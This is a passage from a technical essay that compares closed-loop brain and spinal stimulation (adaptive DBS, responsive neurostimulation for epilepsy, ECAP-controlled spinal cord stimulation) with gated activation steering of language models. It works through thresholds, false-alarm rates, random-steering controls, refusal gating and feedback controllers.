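A signal that hovers near a single threshold can switch stimulation on and off repeatedly. Suppose six readings, 100 milliseconds apart, are 1.7, 2.1, 1.8, 2.1, 1.7 and 2.1. A switch with one threshold at 2.0 changes state five times in half a second, although the patient's condition has hardly changed. With two thresholds, at 1.4 and 2.6, the switch stays in the same state because every reading falls between them.

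Smoothing also helps. Averaging each reading with the one before gives 1.9, 1.95, 1.95, 1.9 and 1.9, all below 2.0. But it also adds a delay. If beta jumps from 1.0 to 3.0, the first average is exactly 2.0, so the signal doesn't cross the threshold until the next reading. That delay may not matter much to patients. *Beta-triggered adaptive deep brain stimulation during reaching movement in Parkinson's disease* compared smoothing over 200 and 400 milliseconds. The shorter window made the stimulator switch more often and shortened the beta bursts, but patients moved no better.

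Waiting before changing the current has a similar effect to smoothing. In the example, no two consecutive readings exceed 2.0, so a controller that requires two in a row would not change the current.

Stimulators also need a refractory period, a pause after each change during which the controller ignores the signal. In *Concurrent stimulation and sensing in bi-directional brain interfaces*, Ansó, Benjaber and colleagues (2022) tested a fast single-threshold controller without one in three patients. The current went from zero to full strength in 200 to 300 milliseconds, and this change produced a false signal more than ten times as large as the real oscillation. The detector registered this false signal as another burst, so the stimulator kept triggering itself at a rhythm unrelated to the patient's state.

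A refractory period of 700 milliseconds or more stopped this cycle, but the device then missed the next real burst, which can follow within about 500 milliseconds. In one patient, Ansó and colleagues compromised by shortening the pause to 550 milliseconds, using filters that recovered faster, and letting the current vary only between 2 and 2.6 milliamperes. Stimulation then came at irregular intervals, as expected if real bursts were triggering it.

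Two thresholds can also stabilize an on-off controller. The simulated stimulator in *Adaptive delivery of continuous and delayed feedback deep brain stimulation* switches on above an upper threshold and stays on until the signal drops below a lower one, which engineers call hysteresis. *Simulation of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Control Schemes* compared a simple switch with a dual-threshold controller that holds the current steady between its limits. The dual-threshold controller reduced the average error between beta and its target by a further 7%, but used more power. Both results come from computer models, so they support the engineering logic but provide little evidence about how patients would feel.

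#### How fast the current should change

Gradual ramps mainly protect the patient. Crossing a range of 2 milliamperes in 250 milliseconds requires a rate of 8 milliamperes per second. *Unraveling the complexities* warns that fast ramps can cause tingling or nausea. Among its nine patients, those with their first implant tolerated fast ramps better than those with a replacement. In *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, Cui, Choi and colleagues (2026) chose an intermediate speed for one man to avoid dizziness and tingling. His current took 14 seconds to rise from the lower limit to the upper and 28 seconds to fall back.

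Besides feeling unpleasant, abrupt changes in stimulation can trigger after-discharges, abnormal electrical activity that continues after the pulses stop. *Applying a Sensing-Enabled System for Ensuring Safe Anterior Cingulate Deep Brain Stimulation* reports this in patients whose stimulation for pain cycled on and off. An eight-second ramp eliminated the after-discharges, but a four-second ramp was too short in one patient.

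A slow ramp also limits the damage from false triggers. If body movement raises the measured beta power for five seconds, the dual mode increases the current by at most a thirtieth of its range, while the single mode would already be at full strength.

### Similar averages, different patients

The single mode can change the current 600 times as fast as the dual mode, yet *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* reports similar success rates for the two (P = 0.51). Medtronic reports that stimulation caused side effects in 8 of 35 patients in the single mode and 5 of 40 in the dual mode, none of them serious. The higher rate in the single mode fits the complaints about fast ramps, but with so few patients it could easily be chance.

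Patients responded differently. A third of those who could use adaptive stimulation tolerated only one of the modes, and the dual mode was the only one in which more patients gained good hours than lost them. Patient preferences are almost evenly split in Medtronic's figures, but Koeglsperger and colleagues report that 17 of 27 patients preferred the dual mode.

Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest the single mode for sudden events such as freezing of gait, and the dual mode for slower fluctuations and dyskinesia. *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease?* also describes the single mode as worth studying for freezing, because long beta bursts become more common around the start of a freeze. But nobody can yet predict which mode will work better for a given patient, so doctors have to try both.

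### Thresholds that stop fitting

*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* gives an idea of how much adjustment the first settings need. Patients made about eight programming visits on average. At the first follow-up, the current was stuck at its upper or lower limit in 6 of 16 brain hemispheres, so the treatment there was no longer usefully adaptive. In one hemisphere, doctors raised the thresholds from 110 and 270 to 250 and 500, in the device's own units. Another patient's thresholds, set from a short recording in the clinic, were too high for daily life, so the current stayed at its lower limit while symptoms persisted.

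Good settings can also stop working. In three hemispheres, beta drifted over several days and the current temporarily failed to follow the patient's needs. Yao, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Full-year Open-label Tracking of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson’s Disease*, followed two men for a year after their settings had worked in a trial. One needed 5 further adjustments and the other 17. Most of these changed the strength of stimulation, but about a third involved the medication or the biomarker. Drift in three of the four hemispheres altered how much stimulation the men received. One man kept the full improvement in his movement, and the other lost a little of it.

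The lower limit on the current guards against such errors. Early controllers could turn stimulation down to zero, which sometimes let symptoms return. In ADAPT-PD, clinicians chose a lower limit that still controlled the symptoms, so a badly placed threshold could not leave a patient untreated.

### One test per prompt or one per token

A gate on a language model can also work at different speeds. CAST decides once, from the prompt. Other gates run the test at every token, which lets them react to what the model is writing but gives them many more chances to make a mistake. If f is the false-alarm rate per test and errors are independent, then over n tests:

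chance of at least one false trigger = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A gate that tests the prompt once, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, steers 1 harmless answer in 100. A gate that tests every token at the same false-alarm rate will trigger at least once in about 99% of harmless 500-token answers (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). To reduce that to 1% of answers, the false-alarm rate per token would have to be about 1 in 50,000.

The harm from false triggers depends on how long each one leaves steering on. If a trigger steers only the current token, an average of 5 tokens out of 500 are steered unnecessarily, which may be barely noticeable. If it leaves steering on for the rest of the answer, almost every long answer ends up steered, typically from around the hundredth token.

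In practice errors are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share a context. If, in an extreme case, false alarms came in blocks of 50 tokens, a 500-token answer would contain ten independent blocks. Only about 10% of harmless answers would then contain a false alarm, but each of those would have at least 50 wrongly steered tokens, so the average would still be 5 per answer. Clustering also makes it less effective to wait for several positive tests in a row before steering. Requiring three consecutive positives would nearly eliminate independent errors, but it would not prevent errors that last for 50 tokens.

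A single test is often enough when the prompt itself reveals the problem, as a request for help with a burglary does, but it works less well when the problem arises in the answer. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied a truthfulness probe to the questions alone in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. The probe's estimates clustered between 0.3 and 0.5, too close together to show which questions the model would get wrong.

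### Steering with backtracking

Cheng and colleagues therefore check the answer as the model writes it. But by the time a probe detects a false statement, the model has usually written part of it, and steering the next token cannot remove those words. Their method, flexible activation steering with backtracking (released in August 2025), goes back and replaces them.

To build the detector, they ran Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023, on questions with true and false answers. They trained a probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer that carry information between tokens. They then kept the 24 heads whose probes best separated true from false. Each probe's weights also serve as the steering vector for its head.

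After each new token, the software averages the 24 probes' estimates of the probability that the answer is going wrong. If this average, p, exceeds a threshold, the software discards the last ten tokens and the model writes them again. Steering then stays on for the rest of the answer, with a strength of αp. If α = 60 and p = 0.6, for example, the strength is 36.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by giving truthful but uninformative answers.

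| Method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| Constant steering | 76.1 |
| One decision, based on the question | 72.6 |
| Check every token, no backtracking | 62.1 |
| Check every token, with backtracking | 80.6 |
| The same, but with fixed strength | 82.1 |

Checking every token without backtracking worked less well than deciding from the question alone, and even less well than not steering. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the intervention came too late. Lateness alone would explain why steering failed to help, but not why it made answers worse. Perhaps steering that began abruptly in the middle of a sentence also spoiled answers that would otherwise have been acceptable.

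With backtracking, the share of truthful answers rose from 67% to 94%, while the share of informative answers fell from almost 100% to 86%. A fixed strength did slightly better on this test than one matched to p, but the matched strength did better on multiple-choice questions. Results changed little for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5 but dropped sharply at 0.6, probably because the gate missed too many false answers. Cheng and colleagues suggest too much intervention as the cause, but that seems backwards because a higher threshold makes the gate open less often.

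Cheng and colleagues tested backtracking itself on only this one small model. Answers to TruthfulQA are also usually short, so going back ten tokens can mean rewriting much of the answer, and there are few tokens in which false alarms can accumulate. In a 500-token answer, a method that keeps steering on after its first trigger would run into the problem described above, but they did not test answers that long.

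### Which rules carry over

The argument for two thresholds is arithmetic, so it should apply to any noisy score. Suppose a gate's scores for six tokens are 1.0, 2.7, 1.8, 2.3, 1.9 and 1.2. With one threshold at 2.0, steering turns on twice and off twice. A gate that opens above 2.6 and closes below 1.4 turns on once and stays on until the last token. Less switching matters most if abrupt changes in the middle of an answer do harm, and the result without backtracking is weak evidence that they do. However, the gate also keeps steering some tokens that no longer need it. Two thresholds also do not guarantee stability, because steering changes later scores. Eshraghi and colleagues calculate, for a simplified linear model, which controller settings prevent such a feedback loop from oscillating.

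Developers also need to recalibrate steering thresholds, but they can do so after known events, such as an update, a new language or a new kind of user, rather than at regular intervals, because a frozen model's scores change only when its inputs do. They should also calibrate on ordinary traffic, since unrepresentative data could mislead them as the short clinic recording misled the doctors. Logging how often the gate opens would reveal whether it is stuck open or shut, as the current was in those six hemispheres.

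Other clinical precautions are less useful for steering. A gate doesn't need a refractory period to avoid measuring its own intervention, because software can compute the score before adding the steering vector. Slow ramps protect patients from tingling and after-discharges, which have no obvious equivalent in a network. A minimum dose makes sense for someone who is ill without treatment, but most prompts need no steering.

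The biggest difference is that software can delay a model's output and undo part of it. A stimulator that responds too late cannot return the brain to its state before the burst. Software can hold back the last ten tokens, discard them if necessary and restore the earlier state exactly. At 50 tokens a second, this delays the text by a fifth of a second. The delay also leaves time to confirm an alarm. If a second, independent check also had a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, requiring both checks to agree would cut the share of harmless 500-token answers with a false trigger from 99% to about 5%. Software could also score the old and new versions of a passage and keep the better one.

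This advantage lasts only until the output has an effect. Once a user has read a sentence, or an AI agent has sent an email or deleted a file, recomputing the tokens cannot undo that. For agents, the gate therefore has to run before each action. A detector that needs ten more tokens to recognise a problem is too late if the agent acts after five.

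## Whether the timing of the intervention explains its benefit

Setting thresholds carefully and keeping delays short is worthwhile only if the timing of an intervention contributes to its benefit. Neurologists have found good reasons to doubt that timing does so in responsive neurostimulation (RNS) for epilepsy, although its contribution seemed obvious when engineers designed the treatment.

### A device built to stop seizures

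Rao and Rolston (2023), in *Unearthing the mechanisms of responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy*, trace the idea to the 1950s, when Penfield and Jasper weakened abnormal discharges in patients' brains by stimulating the cortex directly. Later researchers studied after-discharges, which doctors sometimes cause by accident when they stimulate the cortex to map its functions. Boddeti, McAfee and colleagues (2022), in *Responsive Neurostimulation for Seizure Control*, report that a brief burst of extra pulses could end after-discharges and worked better when delivered early and close to the source.

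RNS applies the same method to seizures. The surgeon fits a stimulator into the skull and places one or two leads at the focus, the area where the patient's seizures start. At first the device only records, and the doctor uses recordings of the patient's seizures to choose the patterns it should detect. After that, each detection triggers a burst of stimulation. The recommended first setting is 200 pulses per second for a tenth of a second, or 20 pulses.

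Rao and Rolston describe the original conception of the device as a "seizure stopper", comparable to a defibrillator that shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. If this conception is right, patients should improve as soon as the device is turned on, electrodes should work best at the seizure focus, and the detector should catch seizures as early as possible. Doctors still place electrodes and tune detectors based on these assumptions.

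### The sham-controlled trials

The main trial, published in 2011, randomly assigned 191 patients with implants to stimulation or to a sham treatment, in which the device did not stimulate. Over the blinded period, seizures fell by 37.9% with stimulation and by 17.3% with the sham treatment.

Much of the improvement under sham stimulation probably came from the surgery. *Advances in epilepsy surgery* reports early reductions in seizures of 34.2% with stimulation and 25.2% with sham, a gap of 9 percentage points, compared with about 21 over the whole period. The gap presumably widened because the effect of the surgery wore off in both groups, but stimulation made up for the loss in the treated group.

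All patients received stimulation after the blinded period, and their seizures kept declining. The median reduction was 44% after one year and 53% after two. *Nine-year prospective efficacy and safety of brain-responsive neurostimulation for focal epilepsy* (Nair, Laxer and colleagues, 2020) reports a median reduction of 75% after nine years. By then, seizures had fallen by at least half in 73% of patients, and 18% had gone a year or more without one at some point.

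The nine-year figures have no comparison group, and the paper rates its own evidence as Class IV, the lowest grade. Patients kept taking medication, which their doctors could change. Patients also left the study. *Neocortical electrical stimulation for epilepsy*, a review of earlier follow-up data, reports that 115 of the 230 who entered the long-term phase remained. If those who benefited least were the most likely to leave, the median among the rest would rise even if nobody improved.

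NAUTILUS, a newer trial, tested RNS in idiopathic generalized epilepsy, in which seizures involve both sides of the brain from the start. There is no single focus to stimulate, so surgeons placed the leads in the centromedian thalamus, a relay with wide connections to the cortex. Of the 87 patients who received implants, 44 received stimulation and 43 received sham stimulation (Uysal, Landazuri and colleagues, 2026, *Responsive Stimulation of the Thalamus for Idiopathic Generalized Epilepsy*). The primary endpoint was the time until a patient's second generalized tonic-clonic seizure, which involves loss of consciousness and convulsions, counted from three months after surgery. This time did not differ significantly between the two groups.

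A post hoc analysis that used every day of the evaluation period was more favourable. These seizures fell by 61% in the stimulation group and 49% in the sham group (p = 0.030). Analyses chosen after the main result has failed deserve less trust than planned ones. However, sham patients switched to real stimulation after their second seizure, so the 49% probably includes some benefit from stimulation, which would make the gap between the groups understate its effect.

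The choice of endpoint may also have mattered. Patients had to have at least two such seizures in three months to enter the trial. At exactly that rate, the second seizure comes after about three months on average, and halving the rate would delay it to six. The endpoint could therefore detect the benefit of a treatment that works at once but would miss most of the benefit of one that takes years to work. After 18 months, when everyone could receive stimulation, the median reduction was 77%.

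### Mostly between seizures

The slow improvement is the first problem for the seizure-stopping account. A defibrillator doesn't take nine years to reach its full effect.

The number of stimulations is another reason to doubt the original account, that RNS works by stopping seizures as they start. According to Rao and Rolston, most patients receive hundreds to thousands of bursts a day, far more than they have seizures. Anderson, Charlebois and colleagues, in *Closed-loop neurostimulation for epilepsy leads to improved outcomes*, report more than 1,000 bursts for every seizure expected from the pre-treatment rate in most of their patients. For example, a patient who had ten seizures a month before surgery and now receives 1,000 bursts a day gets 30,000 bursts a month, or 3,000 per expected seizure. Seizures stopped too early to appear in the recordings can't explain this ratio, because it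 uses the seizure rate from before treatment. Even if RNS had prevented every seizure in these patients, more than 99.9% of the bursts would have had no seizure to stop.

The detector mostly responds to brief abnormal discharges between seizures. Some seizures end right after a burst of stimulation, but Rao and Rolston say clear examples are uncommon in the stored recordings, even though the device preferentially stores long episodes.

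The findings on electrode placement don't fit this explanation well either. Patients whose seizures start in a well-defined place don't necessarily do best. When seizures start in both temporal lobes, outcomes don't depend on whether the electrodes are inside or outside the hippocampus. Some patients with a large, poorly defined seizure focus do well even though the electric field covers only part of it.

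#### Immediate and indirect effects

Kokkinos and colleagues tested the account more directly in 2019, in a study that Boddeti and colleagues describe. They examined recordings from 11 patients and sorted changes in seizure activity by when they occurred. Direct effects, such as a seizure pattern stopping, came within 5 seconds of a burst of stimulation. Indirect effects appeared at least 27 seconds after the last burst and 11 seconds before the next. These included seizures that ended on their own, broke into fragments, or became shorter.

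Indirect effects were associated with better outcomes. The odds ratio was 28 for shorter seizures and infinite for less frequent and less severe seizures. An odds ratio is infinite when, for example, every patient who improved also showed the effect. Direct effects had odds ratios below 1 and were not significantly associated with any outcome.

This evidence is suggestive, but a study of 11 patients can't rule out a moderate benefit from direct effects. The positive finding may also come partly from measuring the same improvement twice, since a patient whose recorded seizures become shorter will naturally report shorter seizures. The evidence that indirect effects cause the improvement is therefore weaker than the evidence that stopping a seizure on the spot doesn't predict who does well.

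#### Quiet days and bad days

Anderson and colleagues also asked whether stimulation helps more when there is little abnormal activity to stop. They studied 40 patients at the University of Utah and divided each patient's days into low-risk and high-risk ones based on the number of long episodes, which are prolonged runs of detections that tend to accompany seizures. They smoothed each day's count by giving the day itself a weight of one half and the days before and after it a quarter each. A day was low-risk if its smoothed count did not exceed the average of the previous week. For example, counts of 12 yesterday, 20 today and 16 tomorrow give today a smoothed count of 3 + 10 + 4 = 17, so today is low-risk if the previous week's average was 18.

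Patients who received a larger share of their first 90 days' stimulation on low-risk days had fewer seizures later. Most patients received more stimulation on high-risk days than a fixed schedule would have given them, as one would expect from a device that responds to abnormal activity. Patients with a larger excess, relative to their seizures, improved less. Taken at face value, this means the trigger was concentrating stimulation on days when it helped less.

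Rao and Rolston cite this result in support of their revised account, in which stimulation gradually makes the brain less prone to start seizures. They suggest that brain networks may change more readily when abnormal activity isn't disrupting them. (Rolston is also an author of the Utah study, so the two papers are not independent.)

The paper says that it does not show causation, and early improvement could explain the association instead. Patients who improve early have falling counts, and when counts are falling, most days are below the previous week's average. Improvement would then produce more low-risk days, and therefore more stimulation on low-risk days. The share of time spent in low-risk periods also predicted outcomes, and it was so closely correlated with the share of stimulation delivered in those periods that the two are hard to separate with only 40 patients.

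### Stimulation on a schedule

A stimulator that runs on a fixed schedule, regardless of when seizures occur, reduces them about as much as RNS does, which suggests that timing isn't essential. In the SANTE trial, surgeons implanted electrodes in the anterior thalamus of 110 patients, and the stimulator ran for one minute and paused for five, around the clock. The median reduction in seizures was 41% after one year and 69% after five (Kwon, Ripa and colleagues, 2018, *Epilepsy and Neuromodulation*), and 75% after ten (Trevelyan, Marks and colleagues, 2025, *On brain stimulation in epilepsy*). RNS showed a similarly slow improvement, from 44% after one year to 75% after nine.

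The similarity weakens the case for the trigger, but it doesn't show that timing is irrelevant. The two treatments had different patients and different targets in the brain, and both long-term results lack a control group. The doses also differed greatly: stimulating the anterior thalamus for one minute in six adds up to four hours a day, while a thousand RNS bursts of a tenth of a second add up to 100 seconds. Good timing could explain how RNS achieves as much with less than a hundredth of the stimulation time. But the anterior thalamus may need more stimulation, or most of the four hours may be superfluous.

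Anderson and colleagues cite one study of temporal lobe epilepsy in which seizures fell by a median of 70% in 32 patients with RNS and 58% in 26 with thalamic stimulation. Doctors had not assigned the treatments at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. A systematic review found an average reduction of 68% with scheduled stimulation of the hippocampus, which is closer to the usual RNS target than the thalamus is.

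A comparison within the same patients would avoid some of these problems. Trevelyan and colleagues describe a small study in which doctors reprogrammed RNS devices to stimulate at low frequency regardless of brain activity. Seizures had fallen by 13% under triggered stimulation and fell by 76% under the new settings. The difference was not significant, because the patients were few and their results varied widely. The reprogramming also changed both the trigger and the frequency, and Rao and Rolston note that long, low-frequency stimulation can work better than the usual short bursts even when a detector triggers it.

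*Neocortical electrical stimulation for epilepsy* found 20 published cases of open-loop stimulation of the cortex, with an average seizure reduction of more than 90%. That looks better than the results of any RNS trial, but the cases come from five small reports, and doctors are more likely to write up successes than failures.

### What still favours stopping seizures

The best evidence for the original account comes from animals. *Emerging Trends in Neuromodulation for Treatment of Drug-Resistant Epilepsy* describes experiments in cats in which triggered stimulation ended epileptic activity more effectively than continuous stimulation, and worked better the sooner it followed detection. Rao and Rolston cite a more useful comparison, also in cats, in which triggered stimulation suppressed the discharges that occur between seizures better than random stimulation did.

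Several groups have since stopped seizures in animals with closed-loop optogenetics, which uses light to activate or silence nerve cells that researchers have made sensitive to it. Trevelyan and colleagues take this as proof that the principle works, but conclude that nobody has convincingly shown it with a device approved for patients. They give several possible reasons for the difference. Most of the experiments used mice, whose brains are small, so one stimulation site reaches more of the network. Light can target a particular type of cell and doesn't disturb the electrical recording. In people, a seizure also spreads outward from its edge, so within moments a burst of stimulation at the original focus may be too far from that edge.

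RNS bursts immediately but briefly reduce the power and synchrony of patients' brain oscillations, which could plausibly disrupt a seizure. Part of the slow improvement could also come from doctors adjusting the detector and the current for years, since a device that works by stopping seizures would get better as its tuning improved. However, the benefit of scheduled thalamic stimulation grew at a similar pace, and it has no detector to tune.

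Rao and Rolston conclude that RNS may still stop some seizures but that slow changes in brain networks probably matter more. That seems the best reading of the evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the trigger helps, because even a slow effect could depend on when stimulation arrives.

### The comparison that RNS trials left out

Comparing treated patients with a sham group can show whether stimulation works, but not whether its timing matters, because the sham patients receive neither the stimulation nor the timing. To isolate the effect of timing, a trial needs a matched-dose group that receives the same bursts at scheduled or random times. Little and colleagues included random bursts in their first test of adaptive DBS, but no published trial of RNS appears to have done so.

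Researchers could build such an arm by recording how many bursts a patient's detector triggers each day and then delivering that number at random times. A thousand random bursts a day come 86 seconds apart on average, so only about 6% of seizures would receive one in their first five seconds. If patients did as well with random bursts as with detector-triggered ones, stopping seizures early could not be the main source of the benefit. Rao and Rolston suggest another design, which sets the detector to respond to patterns that don't occur at seizure onset. The device would then no longer keep a useful count of seizures.

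Either trial would be hard to run. The effect builds up over years and may persist after a change of settings, so patients could not swap treatments every few months. The difference between triggered and random stimulation is also probably smaller than that between stimulation and none. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many patients, or more than 700 instead of 191.

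A matched-dose arm is also uninformative if the treatment itself fails. Kwon and colleagues describe an early trial in which 12 patients received continuous stimulation of the cerebellum, intermittent contingent stimulation, and no stimulation for two months each. Seizures did not fall significantly in any phase, so the trial could not show which timing was better. A useful test of timing needs a no-treatment arm as well as a matched-dose one.

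### Steering random tokens

With a language model, the missing arm costs almost nothing. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, built it by replacing the gate with a coin:

h' = h + mαv

For each token, m is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, regardless of the activation. Setting p = 1 gives constant steering, and p = 0.5 steers about half of the tokens, chosen at random.

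Eshraghi and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to make their continuations of toxic prompts less toxic, and to add fear or sadness to their continuations of neutral prompts. Separate classifiers scored the results. The researchers set α once, for constant steering, and used the same value for every p.

In Llama, steering a random half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from constant steering. Steering for emotions required a larger share of tokens, reaching over 75% of the full effect once the probability of steering each token was 0.7. Randomly steering fewer tokens also kept the text more fluent.

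One example suggests why steering half the tokens can be enough. Given the prompt "Keep in mind this", the model continued with a programming tutorial when it wasn't steered. With constant steering it wrote about a dark forest and a bear attack, and with coin-flip steering it wrote about falling ill with covid and being scared of dying. The classifier gave both steered texts a 98% probability of fear. Once a few steered tokens have introduced a frightening subject, the model stays on it because its earlier output is part of its input, so further steering adds little to a score that is already near its maximum.

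A new gate that steers only half the tokens and keeps 95% of the effect may be no better than chance at choosing tokens, because steering a random half does as well on Llama's toxicity test. Eshraghi and colleagues therefore propose random selection as the control for any method that chooses where to steer.

A fair comparison of two steering methods requires their actual doses to match, not just their nominal ones. The same paper tested a second random method, which flips one coin per text and steers either all of the first 32 tokens or none. At p = 0.5, this method had only about half the effect on fear in Llama that flipping a coin for every token had. But it steers an average of 16 tokens per text, while the per-token method steers about 64 in a 128-token continuation. The paper acknowledges that the ranking depends on the task once the actual doses are equal.

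### Spending a fixed budget

Eshraghi and colleagues later used the coin as a control in *Right Token, Right Time*, the study that sets the same target share of tokens for every gate to steer. They adjusted each gate on a separate set of prompts until it reached that share, keeping steering on because it changes the scores that open the gate. On new prompts, every method stayed within 4 percentage points of the target.

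With the smallest budgets, the two informed gates, which steer tokens that score as far from the desired behaviour, shifted the output two to three times as much as choosing tokens by coin flip did. The difference narrowed as the budget grew, because the methods steer mostly the same tokens when they steer nearly all of them. The choice of tokens therefore matters most when few are steered. The reason to steer few is fluency, which each steered token may reduce, rather than computing power.

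Another test on Gemma compared versions of the feedback gate that each steered half the tokens to reduce toxicity. Perplexity (lower is better) was 8.4 without steering.

| What opens the gate | Reduction in toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| A coin | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 9.8 |
| Recent tokens only | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 9.0 |
| Current token only | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 ± 0.02 | 8.6 |

At the same budget, the full gate reduced toxicity twice as much as the coin flip, with a smaller loss of fluency. Most of the gain came from using the current token, and the memory of recent tokens added a little more.

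Oddly, choosing tokens by coin flip worked much less well here than in the earlier paper, where steering half the tokens gave 95% of the full effect. That result was for Llama, while this one is for Gemma. The prompts also differed, and these texts were only 64 tokens long, which left less room for a few steered tokens to influence the rest. Whether a coin flip is good enough seems to depend on how much stronger constant steering is than it needs to be, which a developer has to measure for each model and task.

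A trigger also has to detect the right thing. Two other gates opened where the model was uncertain about its next token, which is only loosely related to toxicity or fear. With small budgets, the informed gates outperformed these two by as much as they outperformed the coin flip.

#### Equal budgets and unequal pushes

The budget counts tokens, and a token can receive less than the full push. All methods in *Right Token, Right Time* kept the projection of the activation onto v between 0 and 40. For toxicity in Gemma, v points towards toxic text and α is −35. A token with a projection of 38 drops to 3, a push of 35. A token with a projection of 6 would drop to −29, but the limit stops it at 0, a push of only 6. (The software also rescales each activation to its original length, which the example ignores.)

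An informed gate selects tokens like the first, while a coin-flip gate often selects tokens like the second. Part of the informed gate's advantage may therefore be a larger dose per token. The fluency results suggest that this is not the whole explanation, because a larger dose would normally reduce fluency more, and the informed gates reduce it less. A stricter control would match the gates on the total distance they move the activations.

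Another fair comparison would be constant steering at a lower strength. An α of 2 on every token adds up to the same total dose as an α of 4 on half of them. *Right Token, Right Time* uses the same α for all methods, so constant steering always gets the largest dose. In the coin-flip experiments, the best α also rose as fewer tokens were steered, so each method should be tested at its own best strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did something similar for DSAS when they compared methods at equal damage to the model. A developer can use such a comparison to choose a method, but it doesn't separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the dose.

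Both coin studies come from largely the same group and use small models, one layer, and automatic scoring of toxicity and two emotions. Steering was appropriate for every test prompt, so the gate only controlled where in the text steering occurred.

### Gates that choose between prompts

A gate like CAST instead decides whether to steer an answer at all. The published results are enough to estimate the effect of choosing which prompts to steer at random. Each answer gets either full steering or none, so steering a random 40% of prompts would move the average refusal rate 40% of the way from the rate with no steering to the rate with every prompt steered.

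In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the average refusal rates imply that the gate opened for about 82% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones, or about 40% overall. The table compares this gate with one that opens at random equally often.

| Average refusal rate | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 44% | 2% |
| Coin, 40% of prompts (estimated) | 63% | 35% |
| CAST | 84% | 4% |
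| Constant steering | 93% | 85% |

CAST does much better than random steering on both kinds of prompt, so its trigger explains most of its benefit. Random steering does worse when the state that needs steering is rarer. If 1 prompt in 100 is harmful and only 1 prompt in 100 can be steered, then on average 99% of the prompts steered at random will be harmless.

Epilepsy research offers a better experimental design for studying steering, but the possible benefit of stimulating on low-risk days probably doesn't extend to AI models. The informed gates worked best when they steered the tokens furthest from the target, which is the opposite of stimulating on low-risk days. The proposed benefit also depends on lasting changes in the brain's connections, which don't occur in a model with frozen weights.

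## Adjusting the dose to its measured effect

Even a well-timed intervention may not have the intended effect. A current that relieves pain while a patient lies down may be too weak when the patient stands, and a steering vector that corrects one answer may leave the next unchanged or make it incoherent. A feedback controller measures the effect of each dose and uses that measurement to set the next one. The best clinical evidence for feedback control comes from spinal cord stimulation for chronic pain.

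### Stimulating a moving spinal cord

Surgeons place the electrodes of a spinal cord stimulator just outside the dura, the membrane around the spinal cord. A layer of fluid separates the electrodes from the nerve fibres, and its thickness changes whenever the cord moves. *Closed-loop SCS and sensing* (Chakravarthy, Orhurhu and colleagues, 2026), a review sponsored by Medtronic, cites scans showing that the gap between cord and dura widened by an average of 2.2 to 3.4 millimetres, depending on the level of the spine, when people turned from their back onto their front. Coughing, laughing and arching the back also move the cord. With a fixed current, a change of position can alter the dose that reaches the cord by 30% to 80%.

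Patients used to correct for this with a remote control. Some leave the current low all the time to avoid jolts when they move, and so get too little stimulation. Medtronic's first automatic system used an accelerometer to recognise five body positions and applied a preset current for each. In a study of 76 people, 86.5% reported better pain relief or more convenience. But the system is feedforward, because it measures posture rather than the effect of the stimulation. It also misses coughs and takes seconds to respond.

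Each pulse makes many of the spinal cord's touch fibres fire together. Electrodes further along the same lead record their summed voltage, called the evoked compound action potential (ECAP), as a peak, a trough and a second peak. The height from the trough to the second peak grows as more fibres respond. The device uses this height as feedback, strengthening the next pulse if the height is below the target and weakening it if the height is above. At a typical 40 pulses a second, the current can change every 25 milliseconds.

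*Hypothesis for the mechanism of action of ECAP-controlled closed-loop systems* (Parker, Karantonis and Single, 2020) plots the response against the current for one patient in three postures. The patient was most sensitive lying on their back and least sensitive sitting, and some currents produced an ECAP in one posture but not in another.

### How a controller finds the dose

Mekhail, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *ECAP-controlled closed-loop versus open-loop SCS for the treatment of chronic pain*, report that the Evoke stimulator, made by Saluda Medical, uses a PID controller. This is the kind of rule that Babu and colleagues used to raise a robot arm. A simple example shows what its terms do. Suppose a dose u has the effect

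y = gu

where g is the patient's sensitivity, and the target is y = 1. When the cord moves away from the electrodes, g falls from 1 to 0.5.

A fixed dose of 1 reaches the target at first, but the effect then halves. A proportional controller with a gain of 4 sets u = 4(1 − y). Substituting this into the first equation gives

y = 4g / (1 + 4g)

which is 0.80 when g is 1 and 0.67 when g is 0.5. The effect now falls by only a sixth, but it never reaches the target. It can't, because a proportional controller pushes only while there is an error, and at y = 1 the dose would be zero. Engineers call the remainder the steady-state error.

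| Controller | Dose, g = 1 | Effect, g = 1 | Dose, g = 0.5 | Effect, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dose | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Proportional, gain 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| With a stable integral term | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A gain of 19 would bring the two effects to 0.95 and 0.90, but high gains are dangerous when the measurement arrives late. The formula above assumes that the loop settles. If the controller uses each measurement to set the next dose, even a gain of 4 is too high for the loop to settle. Starting from no effect, the controller gives a dose of 4, measures an effect of 4, and then calls for a dose of −12.

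An integral term removes the steady-state error by adding a fraction of each error to the dose:

new dose = old dose + K(1 − y)

The dose stops changing only when y = 1, whatever the value of g. With K = 0.5 and g = 1, the effect rises from 0 to 0.50, 0.75 and 0.88 over three updates. With g = 0.5, it rises more slowly, to 0.25, 0.44 and 0.58, but it also approaches 1.

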